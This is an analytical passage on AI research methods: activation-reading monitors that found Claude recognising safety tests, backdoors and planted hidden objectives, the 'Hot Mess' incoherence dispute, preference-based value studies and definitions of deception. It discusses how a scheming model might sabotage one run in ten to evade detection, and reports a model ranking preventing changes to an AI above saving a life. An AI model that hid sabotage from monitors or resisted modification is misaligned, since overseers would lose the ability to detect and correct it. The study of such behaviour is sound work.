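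This was one small model with a small training set, and Anthropic's own results are better. In the version for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were true, although only 24 per cent of claims about details were. Yet that version had a lower reconstruction score than the small one, 0.61 against 0.70, so the tool with the higher score can be the less accurate one. A claim that is false of the text might still be true of the model, which could be representing something that isn't in the text, but nobody can check that directly. Anthropic's researchers deal with this uncertainty by reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

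They have also found some good evidence outside the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the answer began, as if the model had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and the edit had its full intended effect about half the time.

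The most consequential use so far has been to check whether Claude recognises safety tests. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions showed signs of this recognition 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these figures against what Claude "really" believed, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief. More realistic prompts tended to lower the figure, and adding a direction associated with being in a test raised it. This is reasonable evidence that the measurement tracks something, but the researchers warn that a reading of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

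AI systems took part at almost every stage. Claude wrote the starting guesses, copies of Claude wrote and read the descriptions, and other Claude models judged the claims and graded the results. Claude also carried out the investigation when the researchers tested whether the tool could help expose a hidden objective they had planted in a model. People checked samples, and two authors agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. But people and Claude could agree on what a description means and both be wrong about the activation. The faulty Russian examples are more reassuring, because they were in the training data regardless of what any Claude model wrote about them.

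### Thoughts without a ready sentence

By December 2026, translating activations into text had become central to Anthropic's plans. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim at fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translation into text is going well enough that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The need for these tools is growing because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey puts "thinking" in quotation marks when describing investigations of what a model was thinking, whereas the May announcement used "thoughts"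 without them.

These tools could miss anything that is hard to put into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can find it in the activations. Their tool also can't show how a model arranges its concepts in space, how it combines them across layers, or what algorithm it is running. But it may pick up information that isn't stored as directions, which a sparse autoencoder could miss. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words, and describes how further training gave some oracles blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

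This kind of tool may also have shaped a newer theory at Anthropic. The company's researchers built the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words based on how small changes to it affect later parts of the network. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, they concluded that models have a small workspace of concepts that the models can put into words, used for multi-step reasoning, alongside more automatic processing. Because the lens outputs words, it was bound to find concepts that can be put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens, partly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts and filtering out spurious words, which could make the workspace look tidier than it is.

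The theory allows for processing that the lens can't detect, and its causal claim could turn out to be false. If researchers found multi-step reasoning that depended on information no one could put into words, the boundary of the workspace would look more like a property of the lens than of the model.

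## Bias, variance and the coherence of AI agents

Researchers who can't reliably read a model's goals from its activations can study its behaviour instead. The bias-variance decomposition is a standard statistical method for dividing errors into a consistent part and a random part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* to find out whether AI systems that fail are pursuing the wrong goals or acting at random. Like the psychologist who explained causal reasoning by analysis of variance, they used a statistical tool that their colleagues already knew. They used it to define "incoherence", and other researchers soon objected to that definition.

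### From a survey to a formula

The idea came from an earlier blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. He doubted that smarter systems are more coherent, because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and are still a "hot mess" of shifting and self-defeating aims. He was responding to a common fear that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly enough to cover the Earth in paperclip factories, which assumes that coherence increases with intelligence.

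Nobody had an accepted measure of coherence, so he ran a survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including organisms, well-known humans, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. The six judged how well a single fixed utility function (a score for how much an entity wants each outcome) explained each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. In every category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

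The six disagreed widely, though, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they might have understood the question in different ways. They might also have given clever animals lower scores because people find it harder to work out what those animals are trying to do. One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought the argument implied that more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones.

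In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in terms of bias, a consistent departure from what people want, and variance, or unpredictability. Three years later, this became the definition of coherence. The survey was about whether one entity's actions fit together, whereas that definition compares separate runs of a model on the same task. A model could therefore contradict itself throughout every run and still count as perfectly coherent if it ended with the same wrong answer each time.

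### One question, answered many times

Suppose a model answers the same yes/no question many times and gets it wrong with probability p. Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The average score is 1 − p, and

error = p

bias² = (1 − average score)² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

incoherence = variance / error = 1 − p

A model that fails one time in ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, whether its failures are accidental or deliberate. A high score also doesn't mean that the model is erratic in the ordinary sense. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 scores 0.99, while one that answers by flipping a coin scores 0.5.

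Hägele and colleagues use exactly this formula for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, with each automatic test of the model's code in place of the question. They also use the Brier score, which on a yes/no question doubles both bias² and variance and so gives the same ratio. But their main results for multiple-choice questions rely on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This version averages the logarithms of the model's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, and gives different results for a model that commits fully to one answer each time:

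| Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence (squared error or Brier) | Incoherence (Kullback-Leibler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | about 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | about 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The last column doesn't apply directly to the paper's main multiple-choice results for the leading commercial models, because the researchers asked those models to spread probability over the possible answers. They also tried counting wrong answers but don't report incoherence for that version, since its terms don't add up properly over a set of questions.

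With squared error, incoherence on a single yes/no question equals the success rate. Over a set of questions it generally doesn't, because the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the total error. Suppose two models each get a tenth of their answers wrong on a set of ten questions. If one always fails the same question and no others, its incoherence is 0. If the other fails each question one time in ten, its incoherence is 0.9. The error rate alone would not show this difference. When a question has several wrong options, the measure can also distinguish a model that always picks the same wrong option from one that keeps changing.

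### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all since superseded. They used difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), coding tasks (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

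Models' errors were more incoherent on the questions they reasoned about for longer. This was true for every task and every leading model measured. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since models also got these questions wrong more often, and on a single yes/no question a higher error rate means lower incoherence.

They then split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. They found the same on SWE-bench when they compared runs with more and fewer actions. Short and long runs can pass the same share of tests and still differ in incoherence if the short runs keep failing the same tests while the long runs fail different ones each time.

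This doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model incoherent. A model with no clear answer may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. Some questions also have options that can be made plausible only with a long argument, in which case the variation would come from the questions rather than the model. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit themselves, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

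Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Inconsistency on the hardest questions rose similarly with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Faulty answer keys, which the researchers assume don't exist, could explain part of the pattern on easy questions. A good model would be marked wrong every time on a question with a faulty key, and this would count as bias.

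Size had its clearest effect in a toy problem. The researchers trained small networks, the largest with about 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a long, narrow bowl in four dimensions. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But each network always chose its most probable output, so its behaviour was deterministic and the variance came from starting it at different points in the bowl.

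From these results, the researchers predict that AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If developers choose a bad training objective, however, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a better model will pursue that objective more reliably.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted the same month as the researchers' blog post about their paper, objects mainly to the word "incoherence". The critic argues that the paper defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, then draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be extremely coherent, while a model with a variance of one in a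 thousand and a bias of one in a million would be extremely incoherent. The critic sees no reason to infer that the second model won't coherently pursue goals of its own.

The critic also thinks the toy problem doesn't distinguish inability from a wrong goal. The small networks miss the bottom of the bowl because they can't follow the path, not because they have a different goal.

The critique reminded one commenter of a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to the commenter, the essay describes a mistake in which a researcher builds something out of mathematics or software, names it after a familiar feature of human minds, experiments on it, and publishes the results as facts about that feature. To justify the name, the researcher would have to show that the construction and the feature are alike in every important respect.

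Variance also covers failures with different causes. One agent may lose track of an instruction it received much earlier, and another may never check whether a command is dangerous. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only the first agent. Preventing accidents requires knowing which kind of failure is common, and the share of variance doesn't show this.

A co-author conceded in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the broken model counts as coherent but defended the approach. Researchers have found that a model's loss, its error on the training objective, falls predictably as the model gets larger, and that such patterns often hold from toy systems to capable models. He therefore expects simple measurable definitions to predict the failures of superintelligent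 systems better than thought experiments do. That is a reasonable argument for expecting a trend in the share of variance to continue. But we can't learn by extending the trend whether a larger share of variance makes a system less likely to pursue a goal of its own.

The critic also says that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main figure on size clearly link greater intelligence with greater incoherence. Those two are the toy problem and the 2023 survey. People in the survey judged coherence in the older sense, so the figure puts two different concepts under one name.

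They also disagreed about deceptive schemers, systems that hide a goal of their own until they can act on it. The critic complained that the paper more or less assumes schemers don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is right if the schemer does the same thing whenever it faces the same task. But a schemer that sabotaged a task in one run out of ten, chosen at random to make the pattern harder to spot, would score 0.9 for incoherence. And if a schemer behaved perfectly in every test, there would be no errors to decompose.

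Sohl-Dickstein still thought it would be much better for variance to far exceed bias, because a goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would then change from one run to the next. Many copies would find it harder to work towards the same hidden goal, although a single bad run could still do serious harm.

The researchers later corrected their terminology more thoroughly than the inference they drew from it. In the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised abstract, the models' failures become more incoherent, and "error-incoherence" replaces "incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also added a warning to their blog post that the method is limited in what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the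 paper. The prediction about industrial accidents remains in both the revised abstract and the revised post.

Other researchers have defined consistency differently. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests whether nine leading models have a coherent policy for moral decisions. A model's verdicts should stay the same when meaningless details change and adapt when morally relevant ones do. The broken model that gives one answer to everything would fail the second requirement.

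*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measures consistency by counting the different sequences of actions an agent takes when it repeats a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, averaged 2.3. By this measure, an agent that always reaches the right answer but takes several routes to it is inconsistent. Consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but on the hardest questions the relationship reversed for three of the four models under one way of marking. The reversal fits poorly with the idea that failures on hard tasks are mostly erratic, though an agent can vary its actions and still get the same result.

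### Where an agent ends

To measure an agent's consistency, researchers first have to decide what counts as one agent. Hägele and colleagues treat separate runs of a model as one agent whose answers ought to agree, but one could also treat each run as a separate agent. Biologists and cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about where an agent ends, which involves another statistical tool, the Markov blanket.

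The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for use with diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Suppose a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm may lead a neighbour to phone. An earthquake may also lead to a report on the radio. Someone away from home who wants to know whether the alarm went off should find out about the burglar, the earthquake and the phone call. Once she knows all three, the radio report can't tell her anything more about the alarm. The three variables are the alarm's Markov blanket:

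P(alarm | blanket, everything else) = P(alarm | blanket)

The blanket saves her work because she can ignore the rest of the diagram. Its contents depend on the diagram, though. If she added a faulty wire that can set off the alarm, the wire would become part of the blanket.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others gave blankets a larger role in the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for describing how living things maintain themselves. In this framework, a blanket separates a system's internal states from its surroundings. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has one, and use blankets to define the boundaries of systems from single cells to human beings.

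Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) criticise this step in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, tracing how a technical concept in Bayesian inference came to define the boundary between agent and environment. Their co-author Baltieri (2021) explains that they call the original tool "Pearl blankets" to distinguish it from the more recent and "seemingly realist" use. The independence that makes a blanket useful for calculation doesn't by itself show that an organism has a boundary there.

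Some proponents openly accept the realist reading. *Multiscale integration* states that its claims about boundaries "are ontological", meaning they are about what exists. It argues that blankets result from a system's own dynamics, so researchers who use the formalism let living systems "carve out their own boundaries". *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, by Kiefer and Hohwy, also challenges the critics' view of Markov blankets.

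Their side has a point, because once researchers have chosen which variables to measure in a cell, they have to find out whether its interior is independent of its surroundings given the state of its membrane. But researchers do choose the variables, and *Multiscale integration* itself allows them to favour different boundaries depending on what they want to explain.

Other commentators took positions in between. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from a calculating device, but they see a continuum between the two uses. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because an agent has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. More recently, proponents wrote in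 *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience* that any physical thing looks "as if" it infers the properties of its environment. They say without similar caution that a blanket separates the thing from its environment.

For AI agents, the choice of boundary can change the result. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, so a group was much more coherent than a single run of the same model. A researcher who counts the group as the agent will therefore report a more coherent agent than one who counts each run.

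### Who chose the tools

The Hot Mess study shows most of the signs that a tool shaped a concept. Machine learning researchers used the bias-variance decomposition long before anyone applied it to an AI system's goals. Bias became consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance became incoherent behavior. The researchers chose tasks with known answers because bias has no meaning without a target. The measurements left out the survey's question, whether a single set of goals explains what an entity does, but it stayed in the discussion because critics kept raising it and the researchers list hidden goals among the things they can't yet measure well.

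People chose this tool, as they chose the Markov blanket. Hägele and colleagues avoided AI judges for their main measurements because they wanted well-defined, unbiased measures. The critic believes that a language model wrote much of the original blog post and that this contributed to its overstatements. Even if the critic is right, Sohl-Dickstein had already put the idea in his footnote in March 2023. The dispute is evidence that a formal tool can change what researchers mean by a word such as "coherent" when they discuss agency, but it isn't evidence that AI assistants caused the change.

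## Pairwise choices and the values of AI systems

Researchers often study values by offering a choice between two options. One choice reveals little, but a statistical model can estimate a score for each option from many choices. AI developers use such scores to train language models on what people prefer. Researchers have also calculated such scores from language models' own choices, and in 2025 some concluded that these models have values.

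### From choices to scores

Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the near-twin of signal detection theory, assumes that how much someone values an option varies from moment to moment around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever option seems better at that moment, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a proportion (the reverse of the z used to calculate d′). In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model, with a single score r for each option:

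P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, people should choose A 50 per cent of the time. If A is ahead by 1, they should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by 2, 88 per cent.

This formula became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a network, the reward model, to score responses so that the formula makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that some developers use Thurstone's model instead, and that direct preference optimization, a later method without a separate reward model, still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

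Both models put all the options on one scale, so they can't represent a cycle. Suppose people choose response A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent of the time, and C over A 70 per cent of the time. To predict the first two results, A would have to be about 0.85 ahead of B, and B about 0.85 ahead of C. But then people should choose A over C about 84 per cent of the time, and they actually do so 30 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores are the ones that predict the right total number of wins for each response. If people compare each pair 100 times, every response wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, or half the time overall. So all three get the same score:

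| Comparison | People with a cycle | People with no preference | Best Bradley-Terry fit for either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The model treats a stable pattern as noise, even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of the people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A researcher who collects many judgments on each pair will notice that the model's predictions are wrong, but a developer with only one judgment on each pair can't tell the cycle from noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't be used to identify the types of annotators, and that people would have to rank at least three responses.

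Researchers in this field know about cycles, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that can represent them because it scores pairs of responses instead of single responses. The usual formula also has a fair defence. If people's choices form a cycle, no response is best, so a developer may as well treat the three as equal. But the developer still loses the information about why the responses tied. A developer who knew about the three groups could give each group the response it likes. This loss comes from a formal model that people chose, and it would occur even if no AI system had helped with the research.

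### Utility Engineering

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied Thurstone's model to the choices of language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then calculated a utility for every outcome and checked how well the utilities predicted choices they had set aside.

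The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, and the rate for the largest was below 1 per cent, so it mattered little here that the formula cannot represent cycles. Larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers also asked questions without fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

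Their most widely discussed results were exchange rates. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people in each:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such exchange rates are very sensitive to the fitted utilities. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. With a = 0.5, a difference of 0.35 gives a rate of two to one, and a difference of 1.15 gives ten to one. The fitted utilities in the study ran from roughly −3 to 3, so a difference of 1.15 is noticeable but much smaller than "ten lives for one" suggests.

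To test whether superficial changes affected the results, the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long extracts from programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. When a model answered "A" whichever outcome came first, the researchers took it to be indifferent between the two, and found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. That interpretation is reasonable, but averaging would also improve the fit if the model had failed to compare the outcomes at all.

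These results are good evidence that the answers follow an order, since a model that answered at random would have failed the tests. Mazeika and colleagues introduce the word "value" through their definitions. They call preferences coherent if they are complete and free of cycles, and say that such preferences "reflect a meaningful notion of value". But a program that rated each outcome by how favourably people write about it, and always picked the one with the higher rating, would also have no cycles and perfectly predictable choices. The gambles and the museum question test for more than this, though the museum question, too, only tests what a model says it would do.

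The researchers chose this method themselves, so the formal model again shaped their work. An AI system had more influence on their proposed remedy. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger Llama model play six citizens per question, with profiles drawn mostly from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same choices as this assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but it was learning the larger model's guesses about what Americans would choose.

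### When the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the country preferences depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, which had no neutral option. When a five-point scale let it answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication.

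The two results don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that a model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and a prejudiced person might tick "No preference" too. Khan and colleagues think the answers result largely from how the question is put. It is hard to tell from answers alone which reading is right. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models allocating a kidney hardly ever chose to flip a coin when they had the option, whereas people often declined to decide. GPT-4o may therefore have learned to be perfectly neutral about nationality in particular.

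Limiting the options affects people as well. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two further options to moral dilemmas. When the dilemma was about what to do oneself, both people and models moved away from options expressing truthfulness, care or justice and towards options expressing wisdom or cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the value each option expressed, so an AI system helped determine what counted as a change in values.

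In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were larger for outcomes involving human lives and self-preservation than for world events. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

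Exchange rates also varied, and for the median pair of outcomes the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate as a ratio of two utilities. Such a ratio can change greatly when one utility is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extreme cases. Asking the question without any context, which earlier researchers had used as their baseline, gave some of the most unusual rankings.

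A model that writes a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would say, as a novelist does for a character, without any change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a guess about what the user expects. Still, anyone who wants to know how a model will behave at work needs to know which context to ask in. The original study couldn't have shown this, because its consistency tests changed the wording and added irrelevant text but never gave the model a different task.

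### A stricter test of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think it is better to test whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and made seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

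On average, the models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, but they picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing two versions directly. Larger models did not do consistently better. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 per cent of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 per cent of the time.

The test is harsh because a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, and the choices mostly did rise with quality. It is also lenient, because a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all still passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices were unusually flat across the seven versions, and it showed a statistically reliable upward trend less often than any other model. Its score may therefore be high partly because its choices responded little to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues'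 measure of coherence, like the original researchers', only partly matches the everyday meaning of the word.

AI assistants also had more influence here than in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the seven versions, and after people had reviewed them, GPT-5.5 checked their order. The researchers dropped every set that failed GPT-5.5's checks, so "better" came to mean better as judged by two language models. Opus 4.6 then came first on the test it had written, which could indicate bias in its favor. But GLM-4.5, from another developer, scored less than one point lower, and the GPT-5.4 models gained no obvious advantage from having a related model check the order.

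### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

People usually make some effort for things they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do too. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and got the same orderly results, with utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had set aside. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told a model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

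A panel of three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the work of models told to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could tell.

The judges may have missed differences that a person would notice. They tended to prefer longer texts, and the instruction to try hard made most of the texts longer. But Zhou and Ackerman also measured length and vocabulary by computer and found almost no difference between the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. They didn't test the most advanced models.

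Some consequences did affect the work. The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful than when nothing was at stake. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. The null result undermines the inference from an orderly ranking to a motive, though it does not show that models have no values. If the ranking were the model's value system in the ordinary sense, it should have made at least a small difference to how well the model wrote.

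### Are values preferences?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises a broader set of views that they call preferentist. According to these views, an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible, and with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form their preferences from their values and other reasons, so preferences aren't basic.

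Suppose two people both choose an honest answer over a flattering one, one because she thinks honesty matters and the other because he thinks flatterers get caught. Both choices give the honest answer the higher score, but they would disagree about a lie that nobody could discover. A reward model trained on their choices has to score new cases without any information about their reasons.

Some values may also have no common scale. A woman who can't decide between a career abroad and caring for her father may not be indifferent. If she were, an extra hundred pounds a year should decide it, and it probably wouldn't. Bradley and Terry's model can represent her hesitation only by giving the options nearly equal scores. Thurstone's model can also give them large standard deviations, but that would mean the value she places on each option keeps changing, not that the two are hard to compare.

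*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while they interact with an AI system. If alignment just means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that changes what they want can count as aligned.

The best defence of the preference model is that people can often recognise what they can't define. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Comparing attempts is much easier than writing a formula for a good backflip. A choice can also reflect any reason a person has, including a duty or a promise, so developers don't have to decide which reasons are legitimate. On this view the score summarises people's choices, and nobody has to believe that it represents what those people value.

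This is a strong defence of using preferences as a measurement. It doesn't help much if "aligned" is defined as a high score, because then nobody can ask whether people chose well or whether the system influenced their choice. Reasons also matter most in unfamiliar situations, where developers most need a system to act on the right values.

Some researchers have moved towards such a definition. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a survey of 106 models, defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" in its judgments. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) takes *Utility Engineering* to have shown that models develop coherent preferences, and builds on its method. The signs of a tool's influence are fairly clear: the formulas came first, the single scale reappears as a "value system", and forced choices have become the data. But economists were describing people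 by utility functions long before reward models existed, so the tool already contained a theory of what it means to value something. Critics also continue to ask the older question of why someone values a thing.

### Written principles and AI judges

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles for a model to follow. The model first criticises and rewrites its own responses using a principle. Then an AI judge picks which of two responses follows a principle better. Developers train a preference model on the judge's choices and use its scores as the reward. Responses are still scored on a single scale, but the judge replaces people in many of the comparisons.

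Principles make it easy to express a general rule, an exception or an order of priority. Developers can tell a model to be honest even with users who prefer flattery, which is hard to teach through the choices of people who enjoy it. Anyone can read the principles and argue about them, and developers can change one without hiring people to make thousands of new comparisons.

Qualities that people recognize only when they see them, such as tact, are harder to write down. An AI judge that compares two responses at a time also can't easily account for values that depend on a long relationship, such as reliability over months. People who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires, while the judge may apply only one reading. If the principle is to avoid harm, "harm" in practice means whatever the judge treats as harm, so the AI system shapes the concept even though people wrote the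 words.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives some reason to distrust the numbers that AI systems produce from words. It examines systems in which a person describes what they want and a language model converts the description into numbers for a computer to act on. The researchers tested whether one stable set of dollar values could reproduce the model's average judgments, and found that the judgments weren't consistent enough. They point out that developers take a similar step when they turn a language model's scores or choices into rewards.

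Inconsistency alone doesn't show that AI judges distort people's values, because human annotators are inconsistent too. A judge could also be consistent and still misread a principle every time. The people who wrote the principle could check for this kind of error by deciding some difficult cases themselves before they see the judge's answers. If they read the answers first, they may come to believe that the judge's interpretation is what they meant all along.

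## Tests, AI judges and the meaning of deception

An AI judge that applies a written principle has to interpret its words, and "deception" is hard to interpret. Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception, and their definitions include conditions that most tests cannot check.

### Lying and deceiving

Traditionally, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out that this doesn't require a lie. In one example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without saying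 anything false.

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to believe. It is still a lie if nobody believes it, but it only counts as deception if it succeeds in misleading someone.

The disputed cases matter for AI systems. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to let someone go on believing something false, or to keep them from learning something true. Others reply that a person who never learns a fact is ignorant, not deceived. In another case, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, some would say he deceived her, although he said nothing he believed to be false. A language model that gives different answers each time someone asks the same question may be in Michael's position.

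### MASK

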